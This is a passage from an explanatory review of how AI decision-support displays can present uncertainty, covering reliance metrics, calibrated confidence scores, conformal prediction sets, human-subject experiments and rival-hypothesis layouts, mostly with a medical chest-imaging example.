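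The ideal decision-maker still accepts three wrong outputs with high scores. By the usual definition that is overreliance, but it isn't a mistake, because following a source that is right 17 times in 20 is the better bet. Guo and colleagues instead define a person's reliance level as how often they follow the AI when they disagree with it:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

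The ideal level in the example is 20 out of 34, or 59%. People overrely if their level is higher than this and underrely if it is lower.

A person can fall short of the benchmark in two ways. Reliance loss is what they lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, even if they choose the best cases to follow it in. Discrimination loss is what they lose by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the available gain, which is four cases here.

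A doctor who accepts the software's answer in all 34 disagreements gets 80 right. His reliance loss is (84 − 80) / 4 = 1, and he has no discrimination loss. A second doctor accepts the software's answer in 20 disagreements, which is the ideal number, so she has no reliance loss. But she picks those 20 at random and averages about 76 right, which gives her a discrimination loss of about 2. She therefore does worse than the first doctor, who uses no judgement of his own, even though she relies on the software to the right extent.

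Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained very little from adding human judgement, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI do better together. In another, participants answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected overreliance, and participants did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In the third, on predicting re-arrest, people did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no.

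The law-school result suggests that a display that only makes people warier will often fail to address the main problem, which is that people need help telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

The benchmark also shows two ways a richer display can help. Guo and colleagues note that an explanation computed from inputs the person already has can't improve the ideal decision-maker's choice, though it may bring a real person closer to that choice. Information the doctor lacked, such as the age of the comparison image, can raise the benchmark itself. In radiology, AI models and doctors do seem to have useful information to combine. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compared five AI models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays. Every model contained useful information missing from the reports, which also contained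 useful information that every model lacked.

### What a calibrated score adds

A display with alternatives, provenance and separate uncertainties has to outperform a display with one good score. If researchers compare it with a display that shows only the answer, they may credit the extra panels with a gain that a single score would have produced.

The largest of these experiments found a modest gain. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) ran two online experiments whose hypotheses and methods they had preregistered. Each participant made 40 predictions about people in census, credit or student records, such as whether a student would pass a course. The AI was a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, and was right in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the records.

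In the first experiment, 445 people saw either no AI, the AI's prediction, or the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. The prediction alone improved accuracy a lot. Showing the uncertainty as well improved it a little more, though the gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). It also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy and didn't slow them down.

The second experiment, with 600 new participants, compared four ways of showing the uncertainty. Some participants saw a single probability and others a range, and each was drawn either as a needle on a dial or as a plot of dots. The researchers expected the range to help and the dots to help most, but neither made a detectable difference.

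The first experiment does not establish that the uncertainty display improved scrutiny, because Marusich and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw the prediction alone did better than the AI, and only 7 of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty. When nearly everyone is less accurate than the AI, people can improve just by accepting more of its suggestions. The uncertainty display may have helped people reject errors, or it may have reassured them enough to accept more advice.

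The quality of the scores is another problem. Marusich and colleagues used the right answers to choose and check their uncertainty estimates, which a hospital can't do for a new patient. In their check, the AI's wrong predictions had Brier scores (the squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened) worse than about 0.25. For a yes-or-no question, a probability on the wrong side of 50% always scores worse than 0.25, so this result was almost guaranteed and is not good evidence of calibration.

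### Percentages, frequencies and traffic lights

Cao and colleagues split their results by whether the AI was right. Their AI, a small image classifier, got 12 of the 15 moles right (80%), while participants averaged 53% alone and 67% with its help. Each participant saw one of four displays: no score, the classifier's raw score, a calibrated score, or the calibrated score as a frequency. Participants who saw the frequency read, for example, that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar moles benign and would be correct on 51 of them.

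| Display | Switches to wrong advice, when the participant had first disagreed |
|---|---|
| No score | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The differences are not significant, though with so few cases the experiment could easily have missed a real one. It found no sign that a score reduced overreliance.

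The frequency wording was, however, the only format in which people switched more often when the classifier was more confident. It also reduced false reassurance. When the AI agreed with a participant's wrong answer, those who saw no score became 13 points more confident on average, while those who saw frequencies became slightly less confident. The frequency group didn't report understanding the score any better than the other groups.

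Following the score more closely helps only if the score is low when the AI is wrong. One of the AI's three errors was a melanoma that it classified as benign with a raw score of 94%. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, 86% of participants had correctly identified it as cancer. A display that led them to trust high scores would have made them more likely to abandon the right answer.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to answer ten customer emails by choosing from eight template replies ranked by an AI. Half saw the AI's uncertainty as decimals and half saw it as traffic lights. The AI ranked a wrong reply first for two of the emails, and the right reply was second both times.

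More people chose correctly with decimals for one of these emails and with traffic lights for the other. In the first, the wrong reply scored 0.50 and the right one 0.24, which appeared as yellow and red lights. Of those who saw decimals, 96% chose correctly, compared with 84% of those who saw lights. In the second, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both replies had a yellow light. Of the traffic-light group, 88% chose correctly, compared with 66% of the decimal group. The researchers suggest that the red light put people off the right reply in the first email, while the matching yellow lights made people compare the replies in the second.

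Two emails are too few to show which format is better, particularly as the groups also differed significantly on an email where the AI was right, and the researchers could not explain why. But the result is a useful warning about colour thresholds, because whoever decides where yellow becomes red also decides which differences users will notice.

Most of this evidence comes from people who were not experts in the task. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested showing the AI's certainty to clinicians. In one, with 91 participants reading electrocardiograms for signs of a heart attack, the certainty score improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the score was high. The reviewers thought this might be automation bias. In the other, with 220 physicians reading chest X-rays, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's certainty was low.

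Question-answering research also suggests that a confidence score alone has a limited effect. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.

### When the score is wrong

People can learn to correct a badly calibrated score if they find out quickly when it was wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, an AI's claim about which colour was most common, and its confidence. The colours were equally common, so participants could judge the claim only by learning what the confidence score meant. They received feedback after each of 50 trials.

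Participants with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong claims at first, but 19% by the last ten trials, about the same as people who had seen properly centred scores. Learning was much harder when the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. With reversed scores, 44% of participants never learned to use the score well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

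Li and Steyvers modelled how people translate a stated confidence *c* into a belief *v* about how likely the AI is to be right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is sensitivity to its score. A person who took every score at face value would have *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. After each trial, participants adjusted both values in proportion to how surprised they were. On average, they started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, although *w* varied widely between people. A doctor who started with those averages would treat "pneumonia, 60%" as about 71%, so even a perfectly calibrated score could leave him overconfident in the software.

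Giving fifty answers in nine minutes, with instant feedback on each, is an unusually good way to learn, but a doctor may not find out that a patient had oedema until days later, if at all.

Scores that are too low also cause problems. In two experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), underconfident scores led people to disregard the AI more often, so its help improved their accuracy less.

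Some researchers have tried adjusting scores to suit the people reading them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adjusted a calibrated model's scores using prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities, and reported better decisions. It also describes a 2022 study in which overstating the AI's confidence made people more accurate. This probably works for the same reason that accepting more advice could have helped in the Marusich experiment. If the AI is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them defer to it, even a misleading score, will raise their average accuracy. But they will also accept more of its errors, so a professional whose job is to catch those errors should not want such a score.

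LLMs often express confidence in words, and many of their statements carry no indication of confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that readers take a statement without hedges as confident, and that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones whether or not they are correct. They think phrases such as "I'm not sure" could help users, but the experiments they review on reliance on LLMs mostly asked people whether a single factual statement was true. A clinical answer might contain ten statements, and a doctor can't tell from a hedge at the top which of them to check.

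### When one score is enough

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. Software that is right for 80 of every 100 patients could print "80%" beside every output and be perfectly calibrated, but no doctor could use the score to find the 20 errors. Suppose it instead gave 96% to fifty patients and 64% to the other fifty, and was right for 48 of the first group and 32 of the second. It would still be calibrated, but 18 of the 20 errors would be in the second group. The hospital could send that group to a second radiologist without relying on anyone to interpret a percentage.

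One score is probably enough for a decision like this, where the response depends only on how likely the output is to be wrong, whatever the cause. The hospital also has to check that the scores stay calibrated for its own patients. Under these conditions, extra panels would take up the doctor's time and might not change what he does.

A single score is a poor guide when the right response depends on why the output might be wrong, or on what else could be true. It can also mislead when it is calibrated on average but not for the patient in front of the doctor. For example, software might show a diagnosis with a score of 94% for 1,000 patients and be right for 940 of them, but for only 25 of the 50 who have a severe curvature of the spine. It would be right for 915 of the other 950, or 96%, so an audit of all 1,000 would find nothing wrong with the score. Participants in the dot experiment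 learned their exception from experience, but the doctor is unlikely to learn this one that way because he might see only a few such patients a year.

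## How to show a list of candidate answers

A display could replace "pneumonia, 60%" with a short list of diagnoses. Designers have three common ways of deciding what goes on it.

A top-k list always shows the k most probable answers. With k = 3, the chest patient's list contains pneumonia, oedema and collapsed lung tissue. A patient who clearly has pneumonia also gets three diagnoses, two of which are there only to fill the list. A probability cut-off shows every answer above a chosen level. With a cut-off of 0.15, the first patient's list has two diagnoses and the second patient's has one. But someone has to choose the level, and 0.15 means little if the model's probabilities are unreliable.

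Conformal prediction uses past cases to set the cutoff for including an answer, so that the list contains the right answer at a rate the designer has chosen, such as 90%. Researchers call the list a prediction set and this rate coverage. The length of the list varies with the model's uncertainty.

A list of candidate answers can include the right one even when the top answer is wrong. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested cancer classifiers and found that the list of candidate labels (the conformal set) contained the right label for 79.7% of the samples that the model had misclassified. In one breast-cancer case, the list did not settle the patient's level of HER2, a protein that guides treatment, so a doctor would know to order a test for it. Showing the list would correct at most 79.7% of these errors, and fewer if users sometimes pick the wrong label from it.

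### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The usual version is split conformal prediction, which Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, set out as follows.

1. Collect n past cases that played no part in training the model and whose true diagnosis is known. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A score of 0.10 means the model was nearly sure of the right answer, and 0.95 means it had almost dismissed it.
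2. Choose an error rate α, which is 0.1 for 90% coverage. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". This score is the threshold.
3. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis as 1 minus its probability, and list each one that scores at or below the threshold.

With n = 19 and α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.80, the chest image gives this result:

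| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

A probability cut-off of 0.20 would produce the same list, but here the 0.20 came from 19 patients rather than from someone's judgement.

The new patient's score for her true diagnosis (which nobody knows yet) can fall in any of 20 positions when ranked with the 19 old scores. If she is no different from the earlier patients, each position is equally likely. In 18 of the 20, her score is at or below the threshold and the true diagnosis is on the list, which is why the method has a 90% chance of including it.

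The assumption, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the 20 patients would not change the statistics. It can fail if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts receiving sicker patients after collecting the 19 cases.

The argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, so it helps with overconfident models that would hide too many alternatives under the FDA's "highly improbable" exception. If a model is overconfident everywhere, it will often have given the true diagnosis a tiny probability in the past cases, which raises the conformal threshold. At a threshold of 0.97, a diagnosis of oedema with a probability of 0.04 stays on the list.

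The number of past cases limits the coverage a designer can ask for. For 99% coverage with 19 cases, the position rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the list has to include every diagnosis. The hospital would need at least 99 cases to leave any out.

(Designers often use a more elaborate score that adds up the probabilities from the top of the ranking downwards, which makes lists longer for hard cases. The simple score can also produce an empty list. If the threshold were 0.35, no diagnosis for the chest patient would qualify, and the display should then tell the doctor that the system can't help.)

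### Coverage is an average

The 90% means that, over many patients, about 90% of the lists will include the correct diagnosis. It doesn't mean that the chest patient has a 90% chance of having one of the two listed diagnoses, and the model's own probabilities for those two add up to only 85%. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes mistakenly describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. A guarantee for each individual patient is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

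The 90% coverage is also an average over the different sets of past cases the hospital could have collected. With only 19 cases, there is roughly a one in twelve chance that the real coverage is below 80%. With 1,000, it will usually be within two percentage points of 90%.

Good average coverage, like good average calibration, can hide poor results for a group. The list could omit the right diagnosis for half the patients with severely curved spines and still include it for 90% of all patients. Designers can run the procedure separately for each group, but then each group needs enough past cases of its own.

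Rare diagnoses have the same problem. If one patient in a hundred has a particular condition, the software could leave it off every list and lose only one percentage point of coverage. This matters because doctors may use the list to rule out conditions that make a treatment risky, as clinicians said they would in interviews described by Hullman and colleagues. A doctor about to give fluids might check that oedema isn't on the list, but he can't tell from 90% overall coverage how often the list omits oedema when the patient has it.

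*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) changed the score to improve lists for rare classes. Accuracy rose on the classes where it had been lowest, with a slight drop where it had been highest. But the decision-makers were simulated, and one always picked the right answer if it was on the list, which real people often fail to do.

### Whether people choose better with a list

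An early experiment found little benefit from showing people more than one suggestion. In *Communicating Uncertain Information from Deep Learning Models in Human Machine Teams* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2020), 286 people tried to name the subject of each of 24 photographs. Some had no help. Others saw either one suggestion from an image-recognition model or a ranked list of five, with or without bars showing the model's confidence. Another group saw the five suggestions in alphabetical order.

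People without help gave the exact label for 25% of the images, while the groups with suggestions averaged between 46% and 50%. Accuracy was 50% with five ranked suggestions and 47% with one, a difference the researchers considered weak. The confidence bars made no significant difference to accuracy.

Even the rise from 25% probably reflects vocabulary as much as recognition. Participants typed their answers into an empty box, so someone who wrote "hardware" for a picture of a nail was wrong under the strictest scoring. When the researchers also accepted the right broad category, people without suggestions scored 75% and people with them scored 74% to 79%. The researchers included images that the model had got wrong but did not report the results for those images separately, so the experiment can't show whether a list helped people catch errors.

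Conformal sets did better in a preregistered trial. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 people for three tasks: recognising an object shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence (as a person or a place, for example). For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list, told participants that coverage, and hid the model's ranking and probabilities.

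| Task | Model's top answer correct | Average length of conformal set | Gain over no help | Gain over top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The gains are differences in average accuracy, measured in standard deviations. All six were statistically significant. People were also more accurate with the top-three list than with no help on emotions and names, but the difference on objects wasn't significant. Conformal sets didn't consistently save time, although people classified names faster with them.

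People benefit when the length of the list varies with the model's uncertainty. But Cresswell and colleagues found that conformal sets helped most when they contained only one answer, leaving no alternatives to compare. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling people when they can stop considering alternatives, which is useful but different from getting them to scrutinize the answer.

The trial also had no group that saw only the model's top answer. On the emotion and name tasks, people shown conformal sets were less accurate than the model alone, so they could have improved just by deferring to it more, as in the Marusich experiments.

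Picking from the list was often the hard part. In the emotion task, the set contained the right answer about 92% of the time, but people with sets were right only 59% of the time. In roughly a third of cases, then, the right answer was in front of them and they chose something else. (Some of these may be fair disagreements about what emotion a comment expresses.)

### Unfamiliar images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on catching errors. In a preregistered experiment, 600 people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. They saw either no prediction, the model's top answer with its score, its top ten answers with their scores, or a conformal set without scores, sorted from most to least likely. They could also search for any other label.

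Twelve of the 16 photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which the model had not been trained to handle. The model's top answer was almost always wrong for the hard ones among these. The researchers split them into two halves by the length of the conformal set, which averaged 30 labels in one half and 91 in the other.

| Display | Right label shown (shorter sets) | People correct | Right label shown (longer sets) | People correct |
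|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| Top answer | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

The evidence for showing alternatives looks strong when the sets are shorter. People did worse with a single wrong answer than with no help, while a conformal set raised their accuracy from 17% to 45%.

With the longer sets, conformal prediction was no better than no help. The top-ten list, which usually lacked the right label, was much worse than no help and worse than a single answer that was nearly always wrong. People can dismiss one bad suggestion fairly easily, but ten may make them think the answer must be among them. When Zhang and colleagues asked about strategies, 60% of participants shown a single answer described searching the other labels for a better match, compared with 23% of those shown ten answers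 and 28% of those shown conformal sets. Nearly half of the conformal group never went outside the list on the altered photographs.

Lists also lowered accuracy when the model was right. On easy altered photographs, where the top answer was always correct, people got 90% right with the single answer, 86% with ten and 80% with the conformal set. That is a loss of 10 points for the conformal set, compared with a gain of 28 when the top answer was wrong in the results for shorter sets. By this rough estimate, the set improves overall accuracy only if the top answer is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. A hospital that cares more about missed errors than about needless rejections would accept a list at a lower error rate.

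On unaltered photographs that were hard for the model, accuracy was 74% with sets averaging eight labels, 64% with the top ten labels and 56% with the single answer, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Accuracy with the sets was 53% where they averaged 51 labels.

The altered photographs broke exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer applied. The sets still usually contained the right label because the model became less confident and the sets grew. An unfamiliar case is more dangerous when the model is confident and wrong, as when a patient's curved spine leads it to report "pneumonia, 94%". Her list would stay short, so the doctor would have no warning.

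### Requiring people to choose from the list

If people choose badly from lists and also have bad reasons for answering outside them, a designer might require them to choose from the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 judgements about images in 16 categories. In the strict version, people had to choose from the conformal set. In the lenient version, they could also pick "Other" and give a different answer.

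The strict version was more accurate across the useful range of coverage levels, even though it guarantees an error whenever the right answer is missing from the list. People who are free to choose an answer outside the list can do so too often. If the list has 95% coverage and a person chooses outside it in 12 cases out of 100, the right answer is missing in only five cases on average, so at least seven of those 12 choices are mistakes.

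The participants were members of the public, who got 76% right alone, compared with 85% for the classifier. Restricting people who know less than the model is a good way to raise accuracy, but a doctor may know things that the model doesn't. If she has just seen the patient's swollen legs and oedema isn't on the list, she needs to be able to choose an answer outside it. For a high-risk system in the EU, a strict list would also conflict with Article 14.

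*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes later work by the same group on the trade-off between accuracy and "counterfactual harm" to experts. This harm occurs when a restricted list causes an error in a case that the person would have got right alone. Accuracy can improve on average even when there are many such cases.

### Unequal effects across groups

A list can help with some groups of people more than others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report a second preregistered trial, with 600 people and three new tasks. Participants identified occupations from photographs, occupations from written biographies, or emotions from recorded voices. The researchers compared no help with three kinds of list: an ordinary conformal set, a conformal set with equal coverage for each group, and a set made using a probability cut-off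 chosen to give a certain average length.

Equal coverage made the benefits less equal than ordinary conformal sets did in all three tasks, even though it sounds fairer. In the photograph task, equal-coverage sets multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.37 for pictures of younger people and by 0.91 for pictures of older people, compared with 1.34 and 1.08 for ordinary sets. The equal-coverage lists may therefore have made people less accurate on pictures of older people, though the 0.91 was not statistically significant.

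Longer lists are the likely reason. The model was less accurate on older people, so the only way to raise their coverage was to lengthen their lists, and people do worse with longer lists. The probability cut-off gave the most even benefits on photographs, at 1.19 and 1.17, but on biographies it was about as uneven as equal coverage.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising the length of the lists instead. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) follows that advice and studies a method that reduces the difference in length by grouping similar cases regardless of who they involve. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) tries to reduce disparities while keeping coverage at a set level for each group.

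Equal length would be a risky rule for the patients with curved spines. In the photograph task, coverage under ordinary sets differed by 11 percentage points between the best- and worst-covered age groups. If coverage were 92% for most patients and 50% for one group, a short list would omit the right diagnosis for half of that group. The trial doesn't show that people would do well with such lists, and the top-ten results on altered photographs suggest they would do badly. It would be better not to show the list for such patients until the hospital has enough cases to improve the model.

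### Evidence from professionals

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, mostly recruited online, doing tasks that needed no training. A list of alternatives could be more useful to doctors, who can often check an alternative by examining the patient or ordering a test, which the participants could not do with a photograph of a nail. But doctors also have less time than Zhang's participants, who spent more than a minute on each image, and that could make a list less useful to them.

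Recent trials with clinicians mostly have not settled the question. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed patients for disease of the larynx, first alone and then with a card from an AI system. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. They corrected 99 of their 402 initial errors and changed 43 of their 398 correct answers to wrong ones. The model alone was right for 71.4% of the patients.

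The card was particularly useful for precancerous and malignant lesions, where clinicians identified 75% of cases with it and 54% without it, while false alarms barely increased. But the study only compared using the card with not using it, so it didn't test whether showing several candidate answers works better than showing one.

### What a doctor should do with a set

Hullman and colleagues make the more basic objection that nobody can say how best to use a prediction set. With calibrated probabilities and no other information, the doctor can in principle find the best decision by weighting the harm of each possible mistake by its probability and picking the action with the lowest expected harm. But a conformal set, as researchers usually present it, doesn't show which items are more likely.

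The list for the chest patient contains pneumonia and oedema, and the doctor has to decide whether to give fluids now or wait for a heart ultrasound. Suppose that giving fluids to a patient with oedema does 6 units of harm, making a patient with pneumonia wait does 4, and the other combinations do none.

| How the doctor reads the list | Expected harm of fluids | Expected harm of waiting | Decision |
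|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's probabilities (60% and 25%) | 1.5 | 2.4 | Give fluids |
| Uses his own experience of five pneumonias for every oedema, scaled to add up to 90% | 0.9 | 3.0 | Give fluids |
| Treats the two as equally likely | 3.0 | 2.0 | Wait |
| Guards against the worst case | 6.0 | 4.0 | Wait |

Only the first reading requires information beyond the list itself. Hullman and colleagues think people might use any of the other three as strategies, and these lead to different decisions even when the screen shows the same two words.

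Kiyani and colleagues (2025), whose result Hullman and colleagues discuss, offer one reply. If the doctor wants to protect himself against bad outcomes and knows only the list and its coverage, the best strategy is the last one in the table. He should consider the worst outcome of each action across all the diagnoses on the list, and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Hullman and colleagues accept that this may be reasonable in medicine. Even so, the strategy gives full weight to every diagnosis on the list, however unlikely, and ignores a deadly one that was narrowly left off.

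Another reply is that people don't use probabilities ideally either, as Hullman and colleagues concede. A list can still be worthwhile because it saves attention. A doctor who can't consider every possible cause of breathlessness can start with the two on the list. The Cresswell trial supports this up to a point, since people did better with sets even without being told how to use them.

For a display with a handful of diagnoses, the simplest option is to print the probabilities next to the list. This is harder with 1,000 labels because the data needed to calibrate all the probabilities grows very quickly with the number of labels, which is also why conformal sets are most attractive there. Printing the probabilities also doesn't account for information the doctor has but the model lacks. Once he has seen swollen legs, neither the 25% nor the 90% coverage describes his patient any longer,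 and he has to adjust both himself.

### Size, order and probabilities

Shorter lists are generally better if they still contain the right answer. When Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the sets in the emotion task from an average of 2.5 labels to 2.8, accuracy fell from 59% to 57%. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% may do more harm than good if the extra diagnoses make the right one harder to pick out.

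A hospital could find the best coverage level by testing different levels on its own staff. A set of 120 past cases allows 120 possible thresholds, and testing each one separately would take a lot of people. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez developed a more efficient method. They assume that someone who finds the right answer on a list would also find it on any shorter list that still contained it, and that someone who misses it would also miss it on a longer one. A tester can then start with the middle threshold, and each response settles the result for about half of the remaining thresholds, so a round takes about seven responses instead of 120. Nobody can verify the assumption for an individual, but people in their study did better on average with shorter lists, except on very easy images.

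A display should probably not show a list that is too long to check. Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions for hard, unfamiliar images that need very long lists, since their participants did just as well without them. A hospital could still use the list's length, for example by sending any patient with more than five candidate diagnoses straight to a radiologist.

A deadly condition needs its own rule, because any list based on probability can leave it out. The hospital could set a separate threshold for that condition using past patients who had it, but it would need at least 99 of them to guarantee 99% coverage. With fewer, it could keep the condition on the screen regardless of its probability, apart from the ranked diagnoses so that the doctor doesn't mistake it for a likely one.

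Ranking the list by probability is a sensible default. In the experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, people found an alphabetical list significantly harder to use than the same list in ranked order, and they were no more accurate with it (47% against 49%). However, people may look only at the first item in a ranked list. Of the 26 people in Zhang's conformal group who said they trusted the predictions, half said they concentrated on the top ones.

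The fluids example supports showing probabilities better than the experiments do. A doctor weighing a likely diagnosis against a dangerous one needs to know that the probability of oedema is 25% and not 2%. Subramanian's confidence bars didn't improve accuracy, and the Cresswell trial found gains without showing any probabilities. Zhang's top-ten list had scores and beat the conformal set on easy altered photographs, but the lists also differed in length, so the scores may not be the reason.

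If the display also shows coverage, it should describe the figure as a record of past performance, such as "lists like this included the right diagnosis for 90 of 100 past patients". A bare "90%" above pneumonia at 60% and oedema at 25% would look like an incorrect total, because those two add up to 85%.

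## How to show rival interpretations and the evidence for each

A prediction set works when every possible answer is a label on a fixed list. Some alternatives are interpretations of what is happening, or courses of action, and nobody can list them all in advance, so a designer can't use past cases to guarantee how often the display will include the right one.

For the chest patient, "pneumonia" and "pulmonary oedema" are labels. The doctor is really choosing between accounts such as these:

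- An infection began in the last few days and produced the shadow in her right lung.
- Her heart is failing and fluid is collecting in her lungs.
- The shadow is an old scar, and she is breathless because of a blood clot in an artery of the lung, which a plain chest image rarely shows.

The list in the previous section would have left out the third account, a clot, because it groups clots under "everything else" at 0.05. This account also requires the software to be wrong about the shadow. If the account is true, antibiotics won't help the patient and she could die within hours.

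### Flight plans and naval displays

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied this problem by giving 30 airline pilots a computer tool for steering a flight around bad weather. Ten pilots could only sketch routes on a map, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and saw a suggested route as soon as each case opened.

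In the third of the four cases, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested flying between two severe thunderstorms. One of the ten sketchers chose that route unprompted, compared with three of the pilots who could ask for a route and four of those who saw the suggestion automatically. The groups were so small that a gap as large as one against four would occur by chance in about three out of ten experiments, even if the designs made no difference.

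Nine of the ten pilots who saw the suggestion worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketchers, yet they accepted the poor route more often. Several of them produced a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third, rejected it for that flaw alone and went back to the computer's route. They showed no sign of considering that the forecast for the computer's route might also be wrong. An alternative with a visible fault can make the first answer look stronger, so a display should show the faults of every option, including the one the computer suggests.

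Suggestions helped in other cases. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers went south around a storm and into a headwind. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three sketchers had not looked at the wind display. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north.

Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer should offer the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of the storm, so that the pilot would have to compare them. They did not test this. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the computer's options and miss a better one, or fail to notice that an option was poor.

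The timing of a suggestion also matters. Smith and colleagues (1997) studied 27 flight dispatchers and 30 pilots in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and found that an early suggestion can influence how people assess the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report that poor suggestions appeared to do less harm when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's answer. When there is time, a hospital could apply this by asking doctors for their own reading of an image before showing the computer's.

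In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an attacking fighter, and some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship when the ship's own data showed it climbing. The Navy then began a research programme on decisions under stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the prototype display that came out of it. The prototype was meant to support both recognising a familiar pattern and building an explanation that accounts for the evidence. An officer could use such a display to compare explanations of what an aircraft was doing, for example by treating a climb as evidence against an attack.

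### Generating accounts that differ

The easiest way to get several interpretations from an LLM is to ask it the same question several times, but the answers may be near-copies. Ten runs on the chest patient might produce "bacterial pneumonia", "chest infection" and "community-acquired pneumonia", which all restate the first account. Every run draws on the same probabilities, so an account with a 4% chance of appearing in any one run has only about a one in three chance of appearing in ten runs. Nine matching answers are also much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions, because they come from the same training and can repeat the same mistake.

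A better method is to change an assumption and see what follows. Weasel, a planning aid for military analysts, lists the courses of action an enemy might take, given rules that the analyst switches on or off, such as whether the enemy will cover every approach. Switching off a rule brings back the options it had excluded. Hayes and colleagues had watched expert analysts fixate on assumptions, often without stating them, and forget to question them when the situation changed.

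A developer could do the same with the chest software by having it explain the case twice, once assuming the shadow is new and once assuming it is old. The second explanation might include the clot.

Weasel covers only likely courses of action, but its users also had to consider unlikely, very dangerous ones. The researchers had no efficient way to search for those. A medical display would need a separate step for them, such as asking which conditions could kill this patient tonight if the doctor missed them.

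The developer can filter out near-copies by asking, for each pair of interpretations, whether the doctor would act differently and whether he could observe anything that would favour one over the other. For "chest infection" and "community-acquired pneumonia", the answer to both questions is no. Infection and heart failure are distinct enough to show separately, since their treatments differ and the doctor can check the patient's legs for swelling, which would favour heart failure.

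### Laying out the evidence for and against

Intelligence analysts compare rival interpretations using a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA popularised in the 1990s. The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She then works along each row, judging how well that item fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits all of them equally well can't help her choose, however striking it is. She ranks the hypotheses by how much evidence counts against each one, because it is easy to find some support for a wrong idea. Finally, she checks which items her conclusion depends on and what new observation would change it.

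A table for the chest patient might look like this:

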